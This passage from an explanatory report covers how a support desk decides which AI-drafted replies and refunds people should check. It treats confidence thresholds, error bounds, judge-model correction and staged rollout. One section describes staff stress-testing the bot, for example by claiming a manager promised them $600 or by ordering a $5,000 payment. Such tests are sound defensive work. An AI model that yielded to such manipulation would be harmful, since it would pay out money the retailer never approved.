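| 80% | 1,800 | 54 | 0.8% | $8,280 |
| 50% | 4,500 | 27 | 0.6% | $18,540 |

Escalating the 450 least confident cases costs $1,800 and prevents $2,700 in losses, because only 70% of those drafts are right, well below the 80% threshold. The next 1,350 drafts are right 94% of the time, so escalating them would cost $5,400 and prevent only $1,620 in losses. Escalating the second group as well would therefore reduce errors but raise total costs. Even if employees are right only 95% of the time, escalating the first group still saves about $450 a week.

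A useless score would give a flat line, with 3% of the unreviewed replies wrong at every level of coverage. A perfect score would reduce the error rate to zero at 97% coverage, because the 3% of replies escalated would be exactly those with errors. In Ding's tests, GPT-4.1 had a worse curve than GPT-4.1-mini, even though its repeated answers agreed with each other more often.

The comparison between signals can also depend on which cases the curve leaves out. In Ding's test of 50 questions, stated confidence had a better curve than agreement, but his software could read a stated confidence for only 39 of them, and those happened to be a favourable group. The retailer should therefore include drafts without a score when it draws its own curve.

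### Confidently wrong answers

In the table, lowering coverage from 80% to 50% removes 27 errors and costs another $10,260, but 27 errors remain among the most confident half of the drafts. A threshold can't filter out some errors because it separates drafts only by their scores. If a wrong draft scores as high as the best correct ones, any threshold that lets those correct drafts through also lets the wrong one through.

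Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors of this kind in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They collected wrong answers to trivia and science questions, then asked the same model each question 15 more times. If all 15 answers had the same meaning as the first, they called the error self-consistent. Larger models made far fewer of the other errors than smaller models in the same family, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

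Tests covered four kinds of error detector: token probabilities, the model's judgement of its own answer, disagreement among repeated answers, and a small classifier that read the model's internal calculations. All four did worse on self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer. On science questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, the disagreement measure ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one 88% of the time when the errors varied, but only 46% of the time when they were self-consistent, slightly worse than guessing.

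In the same test, the classifier that read a model's internal calculations improved from 79% to 87% on self-consistent errors when it could also read those of a second language model. A larger Llama model consistently made the same mistake in only 9.6% of one Qwen model's self-consistent errors. This figure can't be compared directly with Kim and colleagues' finding that models often choose the same wrong option, because they counted only questions that both models had answered wrongly. The 9.6% is a share of all the Qwen model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions the Llama model answered correctly. Open questions also allow more than three wrong answers, which makes a match less likely.

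A second model is less useful if both models read the same bad document. If the retailer's search index still contains the old returns period, several models can all repeat it with high confidence, and a correct calculation won't reveal that the policy behind it is wrong. An expiry date on the document or a comparison with the payment record can reveal errors that confidence scores miss.

Shaikh calls confidently wrong predictions "the binding failure mode" and proves that the extra cost of an escalation policy depends on how well its scores are calibrated. He concludes that a company gains more from improving calibration than from refining the escalation rule. For the retailer, a better way to choose between an 80% and an 82% cutoff would matter little if drafts scored at 95% were right only 70% of the time.

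### When the human queue is long

The $4 cost of escalation holds only if an employee is free. If 40 customers are already waiting, one more escalation delays everyone who joins the queue behind it. The threshold formula in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) has the same form as the earlier one, but its cost of escalation includes this expected delay. As the queue grows, that cost rises and the threshold falls, so the system keeps more of the doubtful cases.

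In one simulation, an error cost eight times as much as a human review, and each waiting case added a further cost every round. When reviewers cleared cases immediately, the average threshold was 87.5%, exactly the value the simple formula gives. When they had only a 20% chance of finishing a case in each round, the average threshold fell to 27%, because accepting many more errors cost less on average than waiting for reviewers. The share of correct answers, counting every answer from a person as correct, dropped from 99.4% to 77.1%.

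Suppose a long queue at the retailer adds $6 in lost goodwill to each escalation, raising its cost from $4 to $10. If employees are always right, the threshold for ordinary questions falls from 80% to 50%, but the threshold for refunds falls only from 98% to 95%. So on a busy Monday, the desk should stop escalating doubtful answers about delivery times long before it stops escalating doubtful refunds.

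The same formula would let the system answer a question about an overheating battery when the queue is long enough. The retailer should exclude such cases from the moving threshold and put them at the front of the queue. For email, the retailer can also send a realistic reply time instead of an uncertain answer. If the threshold is low every week, the desk probably needs more employees.

Saketos and colleagues also address a problem that arises even without a queue. Their system learns whether an answer was right only when it escalates the case. If its answers to the first few escalated cases at some confidence level happen to be correct, it may start accepting answers at that level without review, and it then gets no further evidence to correct the mistake. Their method therefore uses a deliberately low estimate of accuracy for each confidence level until people have reviewed enough cases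 at that level.

In simulations based on real medical exam questions, treating the agreement score as a true probability led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as the best learning method. When all 20 answers from a small Qwen model agreed, they were right only 79% of the time. An online learning method can detect this gap between agreement and accuracy while the system runs, but it depends on cases that reach a person. A support desk can get evidence about the other cases more directly by having employees check a random share of the high-scoring replies it sent.

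## How much evidence justifies checking less?

Suppose employees at the invented retailer check 300 randomly chosen replies that the system sent without review, and find no errors. This result limits how high the error rate is likely to be, but it doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If the system got one reply in 500 wrong, a sample of 300 would still contain no errors more than half the time.

### The rule of three

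If each reply independently has a probability p of being wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, 300 replies would all be correct only about 5% of the time. After 300 replies with no errors, the retailer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p gives an upper bound of about 3 ÷ n, known as the rule of three. To claim an error rate below 0.1%, the retailer would need 3,000 replies with no errors.

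In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication use the rule for samples of more than 30 patients.

The bound rises quickly if the sample contains errors. It is the error rate at which a sample of the same size would contain that many errors or fewer only 5% of the time. With two errors in 300 replies, the sample's error rate is 0.7%, but the bound is 2.1%.

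| Errors found | Upper bound from 300 replies | Replies needed to claim 1% | Replies needed to claim 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 470 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 630 | 6,290 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 770 | 7,750 |

The bound must be lower when errors cost more. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, checking ordinary questions costs more than it saves when the error rate is below 6.3%. At the retailer's actual rate of 3%, a sample of 300 replies would contain about nine errors and give a bound of 5.2%, which is low enough to justify dropping those checks. For refunds and account changes, the break-even rate is about 0.6%, so the retailer would need a sample of 480 replies with no errors.

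A good system can easily fail that test. If its true error rate on refunds were 0.3%, half the limit, it would produce 480 replies without an error only 24% of the time. In a larger test of 2,000 replies, the retailer could accept up to six errors, and the same system would pass about 61% of the time.

The cost rises steeply as the true rate approaches the limit. *How many to sample?*, a guide to monitoring animal welfare, calculates that if the true rate is 1%, getting an expected upper bound of 1.1% requires 29,799 cases. At $1 a check, the retailer would spend almost $30,000 to confirm a small difference. It would do better to improve the system or keep the review.

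### Why review logs understate errors

When a study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods guide for medical researchers, suggests asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, and how many patients they followed and for how long. A company's review log often falls short on thoroughness.

The log records the errors that employees corrected, so it leaves out those they missed. If employees catch a third of the errors, a true rate of 3% appears in the log as 1%. A manager who relies on the log might think that 10 of the week's 1,000 refund drafts were wrong, when 30 were wrong and 20 of those reached customers.

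Dividing the logged error rate by the share of errors that reviewers catch corrects for the errors they miss. The same correction applies when the log shows no errors. If reviewers catch one third of errors, 300 drafts with no logged errors support only the claim that the error rate is below 3%. It takes 900 such drafts to support the claim that it is below 1%.

The retailer also has to allow for uncertainty in the catch rate, which the earlier example with 50 seeded errors put between 67% and 89%. With that range, a logged error rate of 1% means a true rate of roughly 1.1% to 1.5%, before allowing for uncertainty in the logged rate itself.

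### Correcting for an imperfect grader

Graders also make the opposite mistake and mark correct drafts as wrong. A judge model may do this often. Let s be the grader's sensitivity, the share of wrong drafts that it flags, and t its specificity, the share of correct drafts that it passes. If the true error rate is p, the share of all drafts that the grader flags is:

f = ps + (1 − p)(1 − t)

Solving for p gives the corrected error rate:

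p = (f + t − 1) ÷ (s + t − 1)

Suppose the retailer's judge model flags 80% of wrong drafts and 5% of correct ones. If the true error rate is 3%, it flags 7.25% of all drafts, and most of the flagged drafts are correct. The formula recovers the true error rate from the flag rate, since (0.0725 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 3%.

The formula comes from medical testing. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to judge models and adds a confidence interval. (The paper estimates accuracy instead of the error rate, so its "sensitivity" is the specificity here.) In simulations with 200 hand-graded examples, the paper's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while intervals based on the judge's raw score almost never did.

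Employees have to grade some drafts by hand to measure s and t, and the retailer could use those grades to estimate the error rate directly. Suppose they grade 500 random drafts and find errors in 3% of them. The margin on that estimate is about 1.5 percentage points. If the retailer instead uses the 500 drafts to measure the judge, then has it grade an unlimited number of others, the margin is about 2.6 points. It is wider because, when errors are rare, a slightly wrong figure for the judge's false alarm rate changes the result a lot. If the judge really flags 4% of correct drafts and the retailer believes it flags 5%, the corrected error rate is 1.7% instead of 3%.

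Lee and colleagues derive a formula for when an AI judge is worth using. At a 3% error rate, a judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong drafts must be right more than 97% of the time to beat human grading. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, was good enough to do so, although GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark. The retailer should therefore use human grades to decide whether to check less, and use the judge to find drafts that deserve a closer look.

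A weak judge model can be nearly useless for measuring how many drafts are wrong. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested judge models on feedback about 366 incorrect programs by high school students. The judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would flag 4% of the retailer's drafts if none were wrong, 4.6% if 3% were wrong and 6.1% if 10% were wrong. To estimate the true error rate, the retailer would have to subtract 4 percentage points from the share flagged and divide by 0.21, which multiplies any sampling error almost fivefold.

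*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a better judge, GPT-5.4, which decided whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then corrected its results for 65,704 pairs, assuming those two rates held for all of them.

### Testing the system and its reviewers together

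A company that escalates some cases to people needs to know how reliable the AI and its human reviewers are together. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure this, called Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY). Most of them work at Scale AI, which sells evaluation services and so benefits if businesses believe they need such tests.

If c is coverage, a the accuracy of the unreviewed work and b the success rate of the reviewed work, combined reliability is:

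R = ca + (1 − c)b

Suppose the retailer's system answers 95% of ordinary questions without a person and gets 98.4% of those right, while employees get 95% of the escalated cases right. Combined reliability is about 98.2%, compared with 97% if the system answers everything. Escalating more cases helps only up to a point. With the retailer's earlier figures, reliability reaches 98.4% when the system answers 80% of questions but falls to 97.2% when it answers 50%, because employees are handling many cases that the system would have got right.

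READY looks for the cheapest policy that meets a chosen reliability target. It has three steps:

1. Run the system on a set of real cases with known answers, and record its confidence in each answer.
2. On half of the cases, choose the confidence threshold below which a person takes over.
3. Freeze that threshold and test it on the other half.

The policy passes only if the 95% lower bound on its reliability, and not just the estimate, reaches the target.

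The freeze matters because the version that scores best among many may owe its score partly to luck. Suppose the retailer tests 20 versions of its prompt, each on 300 new cases, and every version has a true error rate of 1%. There is a 63% chance that at least one version makes no errors. By the rule of three, the retailer would then claim an error rate below 1% for that version, even though it is no better than the rest. Testing it on another 300 new cases would expose the mistake about 95% of the time.

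### What READY found in 750 clinical audits

Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, the system searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It answered yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and stated its confidence. The researchers randomly split the audits, using 375 to choose each threshold and 375 for the test.

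Their main target was 76% reliability, but they chose thresholds that reached 81% on the first half to leave a margin for luck. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of policies passed the test with this margin, compared with only 46% without it.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy on the first half, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
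|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review, first half | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to a person, second half | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated combined reliability | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| 95% lower bound | 79.7% | 82.6% |
| Lowest reviewer success rate at which the policy passes | 80.5% | 67.7% |

Chatrath and colleagues attribute the gap to the confidence scores. Sonnet 5's scores ranked a right answer above a wrong one 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4, so a confidence threshold removed more of Sonnet 5's errors.

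Comparing models at a single target can also be misleading. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen had the better scores, but 61.9% of Qwen's cases needed review compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's. This was because Qwen's nearest usable threshold was much stricter than the target required. Gemini-3.1-Pro stated only five different confidence levels, and it could meet the target only if a person reviewed every case.

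GLM-5.2 shows why the lower bound matters. It sent only 10.9% of cases to a person and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, just above the target. It failed because the lower bound of that estimate was 72.5%, below the target.

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that people would get 90% of the escalated audits right, but no one reviewed them. Combined reliability is a weighted average of accuracy on the escalated audits and on the rest. The audits that were not escalated were less than 90% accurate at every threshold, so no policy could exceed 90% overall. Even a target of 85% required every system to send more than 90% of cases to a person.

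The gap between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 also depends on how often reviewers are assumed to be right. If they were always right, GPT-5.4 would need 27.2% review and Sonnet 5 would need 25.6%. If they were right 80% of the time, the figures would be 68.8% and 41.6%.

The assumed 90% may be too high. The published figures imply that both systems had already answered about 55% of their escalated audits correctly. To reach 90%, reviewers would have to correct almost four fifths of the errors without making any correct answers wrong. If they corrected only a third, as the physicians who checked AI drafts did, about 70% of the escalated audits would end up right. Sonnet 5's policy would then barely pass, and GPT-5.4's would fail. A company that copies the method should measure its reviewers' success rate instead of assuming it.

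The audits also didn't involve customer content. A 24% error rate would be unacceptable in a support desk's replies, and the retailer's drafts are already 97% accurate. The method should apply to a support desk better than the review percentages do, because it requires only cases with known answers, a confidence score and a record of how often employees get escalated cases right.

### When earlier evidence no longer applies

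A test result applies to one version of a system on one mix of cases. DPD's chatbot had worked for years before it started swearing, which the company blamed on an update. Chatrath and colleagues set out what a company has to repeat after each kind of change. The table gives examples of their rules applied to the retailer.

| What changed | Example at the retailer | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
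| An assumption about costs or people | Escalation now costs $5 instead of $4 | Recalculate the policy from the existing records |
| The definition of an error | Leaving out the unopened-box rule now counts | Grade the saved replies again, if the log holds enough detail |
| The system or its cases | A new model, prompt, product line or customer group | Run the system on new cases and repeat the whole test |

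The overall error rate can be low even when the rate for a small group of customers is high. Suppose the system gets 1% of replies to domestic customers wrong and 10% of replies to overseas customers. If 2% of customers are overseas, the overall error rate is about 1.2%. A sample of 300 would include about six overseas customers, and even if all six replies were correct, the upper bound on that group's error rate would be 39%. If the retailer then expands abroad and overseas customers reach 20%, the overall error rate rises to 2.8%, even though the system has not changed.

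A new model can also invalidate earlier measurements of the judge's accuracy. Lee and colleagues assume that a judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the error rate changes, which is reasonable if the same model is writing. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested what happens when the model doing the writing changes. He scored judges by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is the divisor in the correction. The score is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance.

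The judge Gemma 4 31B scored 0.64 on one model's answers and 0.67 on another's for mathematics questions, but 0.18 and 0.53 for biology questions. In one comparison, reusing one model's measurements for the other made the better model look like the worse one, with high apparent confidence. The retailer should therefore grade a new sample by hand when it changes the model that writes its replies.

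Changing the judge also requires new measurements. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judge models and swapped the order of the two answers shown to each. The weakest model reversed 32% of its verdicts, and the strongest family reversed 12% to 15%.

### Repeated looks and clustered cases

Even when nothing has changed, repeated testing can make evidence weaker than it appears. Suppose the retailer samples 300 replies a week, recalculates the upper bound every Friday using all replies sampled so far, and plans to stop review once the bound is below 1%. If the true rate is exactly 1%, a single test would wrongly approve the system 5% of the time. Five weekly tests would wrongly approve it about 10% of the time, because each test is another chance for the bound to fall below 1% by luck.

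The simplest remedy is to fix the number of cases in advance and calculate the bound once. If the retailer wants to check the results five times, it can require 99% confidence each time, which keeps the total risk of a wrong bound at 5% or less. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a note on small medical trials, points out that the exact formula behind the rule of three works for any confidence level. At 99%, the bound is about 4.6 ÷ n, so claiming an error rate of at most 1% takes 460 clean cases instead of the 300 needed at 95%.

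Clustering is harder to allow for, because the rule of three does not hold for grouped errors. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* covers children who had received the varnish several times, so any harm could have been clustered by child. The researchers found no harm related to the trials, so they had no data on whether it would recur in the same child. They reported the bound for correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1.

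The retailer can do the same. Suppose it checks 3,000 replies, 100 on each of 30 topics, and finds no errors. By the earlier formula for grouped errors, the replies count as only 3,000 ÷ (1 + 99ρ) independent cases, where ρ is the correlation within a topic.

| Correlation within a topic | Effective number of cases | Approximate upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 275 | 1.1% |
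| 0.5 | 59 | 5% |
| 1 | 30 | 10% |

If the correlation is 1, the retailer has in effect checked only 30 documents. It would learn more from checking ten replies on each of 300 topics, if it has that many. Running the same case through the system several times also doesn't add independent cases. Chatrath and colleagues group repeated runs of the same case, and recommend grouping all the cases from one patient, customer or account.

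### Continued sampling

After the retailer stops checking every reply, it still needs to detect new faults. Checking a random 200 of its 10,000 weekly replies costs $200. If a new fault affects 1% of replies, there is a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) that the sample contains no reply with that fault. For a fault that affects 0.1%, the chance is 82%.

The sample would therefore reveal the larger fault within a week or two. The smaller fault produces ten wrong replies a week, and the sample would take five to six weeks on average to reveal it. By then, about 55 customers would have received a wrong answer. Employees would have to check about 3,000 replies to have a 95% chance of finding the smaller fault in one week.

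These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises every error. If she catches only a third, the chance of missing a fault that affects 1% of replies all week rises from 13% to 51%. Careful checks of 200 replies, with the policy and payment records open, can therefore be more likely to find the fault than quick checks of 500.

The retailer can also put more of its checks where errors are expensive. A fault that affects ten of the 1,000 weekly replies on refunds and account changes costs $2,000 a week. A random sample of 200 replies would include about 20 on refunds and account changes and would miss the fault 82% of the time. If half of the 200 checks go to those replies, the chance of missing it falls to about 35%. To estimate the desk's overall error rate, the retailer then has to weight each group's error rate by its share of all replies.

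Some errors will turn up in any week, so the retailer needs to decide in advance how many should trigger an alarm. Suppose it has accepted an error rate of 1%, or about two errors in a weekly random sample of 200. If it sets the alarm at six or more errors, chance alone would trigger it in fewer than 2% of weeks, or about once a year. If the true rate went back up to 3%, the alarm would go off in about 55% of weeks, and the chance of an alarm within two weeks would be about 80%.

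## How can an organisation raise the stakes in stages?

A thousand correct replies about delivery times are weak evidence that a system can handle refunds. The retailer therefore has to collect evidence on refunds while employees still check them, and then relax the checks in steps small enough that it can recover from a mistake. The sequence below starts with cases where the system cannot harm a customer. The thresholds suit the invented support desk, and another company would need its own.

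| Stage | What the system may do | Who checks | Evidence for moving on | Trigger for rollback | Who decides on moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay | Answer 600 closed cases, half of them about refunds or account changes | Experienced employees grade every answer | At most 15 errors in each half | A changed model or prompt makes more than 15 | Product manager |
| 2. Shadow mode | Draft replies to live cases, which the software records but never uses | Employees answer the customers and grade 300 drafts of each kind | At most 15 errors in each 300, over at least four weeks | A payment command gets past the block | Product manager |
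| 3. Staff only | Answer employees' questions | The employees who ask | Two weeks in which nobody gets it to break a listed rule | It reveals private data or runs a forbidden command | Support manager |
| 4. Drafts with approval | Draft every reply and payment | An employee approves each one | Upper bound on the error rate below 6.3% for ordinary questions | Employees catch fewer than 30 of 50 seeded errors | Support manager |
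| 5. Automatic ordinary replies | Send 10% of ordinary replies, later 50%, then all | An employee reads a random 200 a week and approves all refunds | No errors in 60 refund drafts chosen at random | 12 or more errors in the weekly 200 | Head of customer service |
| 6. Refunds under a cap | Pay 10% of refunds, none above $200 | An employee checks each one by the next day | No errors in 600 automatic refunds | Three errors in a week, or one payment above the cap | Finance director |
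| 7. Wider limits | Pay a larger share, then larger amounts | An employee checks a sample weighted towards large refunds | New clean cases for each new limit | Possible losses exceed the budget | Finance director |

The 6.3% in stage 4 is the error rate below which checking ordinary replies costs more than it saves. The alarm in stage 5 allows for the 3% error rate that the retailer already accepts on those replies. At that rate, the alarm would go off by chance in about 2% of weeks, but if the error rate doubled, it would go off in just over half.

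### Replay and shadow mode

For a replay, the software has to hide everything employees recorded after the customer wrote, because a note such as "refunded $60" would give the model the answer. The software also has to use the returns policy that applied at the time. Employees then grade each draft against the policy and the records rather than the original reply, which may have been wrong.

In shadow mode, the system works on cases as they arrive. Employees answer customers as usual, while the software stores the system's draft and payment command but blocks both. This can reveal faults that don't show up in tests on closed cases, such as a slow connection to the order database. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of guidance on releasing software gradually, advises running a trial that is large and long enough to be representative, and notes that some faults appear only under heavy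 load. A four-week trial at the retailer would include several busy Mondays.

Shadow mode is a poor test of long conversations. The customer responds to the employee's message and never sees the bot's draft, so nobody learns how she would have answered the bot or whether she could have talked it into a larger refund.

### From staff to customers

Employees can supply some of that missing pressure in the staff-only stage by asking the bot for a rude poem or claiming that a manager has promised them $600. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), suggests giving agents to trained or experienced users first. In a case study on a personal-assistant agent, it also recommends attempting forbidden actions before launch to confirm that the restrictions work. The retailer could instruct its bot to pay $5,000 and check that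 the payment software blocks the payment.

Customers first receive AI-written text when employees start approving drafts. The retailer can then measure the system's error rate and the share of errors that reviewers catch separately. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how fast they respond, since few overrides or very short response times may mean they approve without reading. But reviewers also override less when the drafts are good. The retailer can test which explanation applies by planting errors in some drafts, because a careful reviewer will still catch most of them.

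### Why change one thing at a time?

Moving to a later stage can raise the system's autonomy, its exposure or the stakes, and the effects on losses multiply. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, removing the approval step lets five times as many errors reach customers. Doubling the number of cases doubles the number of those errors, and doubling the largest permitted refund could double the cost of each one. Making all three changes in the same week could multiply the retailer's losses by 20.

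The retailer would also struggle to find the cause of a problem. Google strongly advises running only one limited release at a time, partly because overlapping releases can contaminate each other's results. Operators of very large systems cannot always wait for one release to finish before starting another. *An Intelligent, End-To-End Analytics Service for Safe Deployment in Large-Scale Cloud Infrastructure* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes Gandalf, a Microsoft system that compares fault signals with all the releases in progress to work out which one caused a fault. A support desk with one bot can finish one change before starting the next.

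IMDA's framework describes how GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, is introducing AI coding agents in stages. In October 2025 GovTech gave the agents to its own developers only, for use on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. In the second phase, which was beginning when IMDA published the case study, developers in other agencies get the agents, followed by outside contractors. GovTech's own developers, who already know the agents, are the first to connect them to approved outside tools, so no group starts using the agents and the outside tools at the same time.

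When the retailer has to raise one of the three, it can lower the others. Stage 6 greatly increases autonomy by removing the approval step for some refunds, but it covers only a tenth of the refunds that employees were approving, and none above $200.

### A limit on exposure

The retailer can calculate how many cases to automate from the amount it is willing to lose before it notices a problem. Let N be the number of cases a week, x the share that the system handles without a check, u the highest plausible error rate, L the cost of an error, T the number of weeks until the retailer detects the problem, and B its loss budget. The possible loss must stay within the budget:

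N × x × u × L × T ≤ B

Solving for x gives the largest share that the retailer can automate:

x ≤ B ÷ (N × u × L × T)

The retailer should use the upper bound from its sample as the plausible error rate. If it used the observed rate instead, that rate would be zero after a single correct refund, and the formula would allow full automation.

The retailer handles 1,000 refunds and account changes a week. Each error costs $200 and takes two weeks to detect. With a budget of $2,000, the formula becomes x ≤ 0.005 ÷ u. The bound u is about 3 divided by the number of clean cases, by the rule of three.

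| Clean cases | Upper bound on the error rate | Largest share automated | Automatic cases a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 10% | 100 |
| 300 | 1% | 50% | 500 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 100% | 1,000 |

One error in 600 cases would raise the bound to about 0.8% and cut the permitted share to 63%. Faster detection raises the permitted share. If the retailer found problems in one week instead of two, 60 clean cases would support 20% automation.

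At the retailer's current error rate of 3%, a set of 60 refund drafts would be free of errors only 16% of the time, and a set of 600 almost never. The system would probably stay at stage 5 until it improved, or until the retailer found a confidence score it could use to identify a much safer group of refunds. As with any repeated test, the retailer has to choose the set of 60 in advance.

Automation can stay within the budget and still cost more than human review. If the true error rate is 3%, 100 unchecked refunds cost $600 a week in errors. Reviewing them would cost $100 and leave $120 in errors, assuming reviewers catch 80%. The retailer therefore pays an extra $380 a week during the trial to learn how the system performs when nobody approves its payments. Dropping review saves money only if the error rate is below about 0.6%, and 600 cases without an error would support the claim that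 it is.

The formula also works for ordinary questions. The earlier sample of 300 replies had nine errors, which gave an upper bound of 5.2% on the error rate. If each error costs $20, automating 900 of the 9,000 weekly replies puts about $1,900 at risk over two weeks. Automating all 9,000 would need a budget of about $18,700 for the same period. More than half of that is the cost of the 3% error rate that the retailer already accepts.

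### When one fault affects every case

The calculation assumes that errors occur independently. Suppose a faulty update makes the system pay every automatic refund into the wrong account. At 10% automation, the loss over two weeks is 100 × $200 × 2, or $40,000, 20 times the budget. At full automation, it is $400,000. The 60 or 600 clean cases don't show that the updated system is safe, because the system handled them before the update.

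Google uses a worst case in which every request fails. If the retailer does the same, u is 100% and the budget covers only five automatic refunds a week. A daily limit is more practical. The software could stop after ten refunds a day, and an employee could compare each day's payments with the order and return records before the next batch starts. The loss from a total failure would then stay at $2,000, and the retailer could make 70 automatic refunds a week instead of 100.

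The daily check works only if the employee gets the current policy from the person responsible for it, because the copy in the search index may contain the same fault the check is meant to catch.

A small change can affect many systems. Uber analysed 500,000 changes to one shared collection of code and found that 1.4% affected more than 100 of its services and 0.3% affected more than 1,000. The company writes that such changes are no riskier in themselves, but that any fault does more damage. The retailer can try a new prompt or search program on a few cases first, but a new returns policy has to give every customer the same terms from the same day, so someone has to check the document before it takes effect.

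### What should trigger a rollback?

Software companies have long released new versions gradually. The new version, called the canary, first receives a small share of the traffic, while the rest, called the control, stays on the old version. In Google's worked example, a faulty new version fails on 20% of requests, but because it receives 5% of the traffic, only 1% of all requests fail. If the canary's error rate differs too much from the control's, the deployment system should pause and return to the old version, or call a person.

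*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes the shared service that makes such comparisons automatically at Google. The navigation app Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users would notice (Davidovich and Chamley, *Canary analysis*). Davidovich works at Waze.

A gradual release is more informative when it is also an experiment. According to *Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019), product teams benefit most when they release software to successively larger groups and also run different versions side by side. At stage 6, the retailer could pay a random 10% of eligible refunds automatically and have employees keep approving the rest. If employees chose the cases, they would probably pick easy ones, and the automatic refunds would look better than they are. Comparing this month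 with last month is also risky, because a holiday sale could change the refund requests even if the system stayed the same.

Automatic rollback is less useful for a support desk than for a website, because a web server reports a failed request within seconds, while a wrong refund looks like a successful payment. The retailer's software can still stop all automatic payments on its own when a reply or payment breaks one of the fixed rules described earlier, or when the daily total exceeds the cap.

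People have to find the other errors by sampling. The retailer should keep its list of automatic triggers short. Google suggests perhaps no more than a dozen measures, because noisy measures cause false alarms, which may lead operators to ignore or disable the whole process.

During a rollback, the software sends new payment commands to the approval queue and holds any that the bank has not processed. Employees then search the log for affected customers and correct any mistakes in what those customers were told. The retailer may still have to honour a mistaken promise. If the approval queue breaks down, payments should stop, in line with IMDA's advice to deny actions by default when nobody can approve them.

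The retailer also returns a changed model or prompt to replay, which takes little time once it has stored a set of graded cases. IMDA would allow a lighter review for minor changes such as refining a prompt. The READY method requires a new test after any prompt change. This stricter rule seems safer for refunds, since one altered sentence can affect every decision.

### Who decides?

The Singapore framework recommends limiting the users, tools and systems involved in early releases, but leaves each organisation to decide what evidence it needs before expanding them. In IMDA's example of how to divide the work, senior leaders decide what agents may be used for, and product teams plan the phased release. GovTech's account of its first phase describes the controls and the lessons, but gives no error rate that the agents had to meet. Compliance with the framework is voluntary, although organisations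 remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

The retailer should give the decision to someone who answers for the losses. A product manager whose bonus depends on the launch has a reason to see 16 errors as close enough to 15. For refunds, the finance director is a better choice. Reversing a step should require less authority than taking one, so any shift supervisor should be able to return refunds to approval without asking permission. Otherwise, the bot could keep paying refunds on a Saturday night while the supervisor tries to reach a director.

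### Does trust grow from evidence or from habit?

Even without agreed thresholds, people relax their supervision as they get used to a system. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows this among users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can turn on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

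Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one continuous stretch of the agent's work. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble.

Some of the growing trust may be based on evidence. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3. But Claude itself judged whether those tasks had succeeded, and better results among staff do not explain why other users relaxed their supervision.

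Habit could explain other findings at least as well. The longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that better models cannot be the whole explanation, and suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements contributed. It also acknowledges that some users may have changed a default setting only because they found it inconvenient. People who reach 750 sessions are heavy users and may have been more inclined to trust the agent from the start.

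The interruptions are hard to interpret. A user who approves each step can reject a bad one when the agent asks, so she has little need to interrupt. Once she turns on automatic approval, interrupting is her main way to object. Anthropic points out that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. The study did not measure how many wrong actions users let through, so it cannot show whether their trust was justified. The most likely explanation is a mixture of learning and convenience, in unknown proportions.

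Experience is a particularly unreliable guide for an employee who approves drafts, because it leaves out the errors she misses, as does the review log. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code mostly write software that they can test. Anthropic cautions that trust may develop more slowly where checking an output takes as much expertise as producing it.

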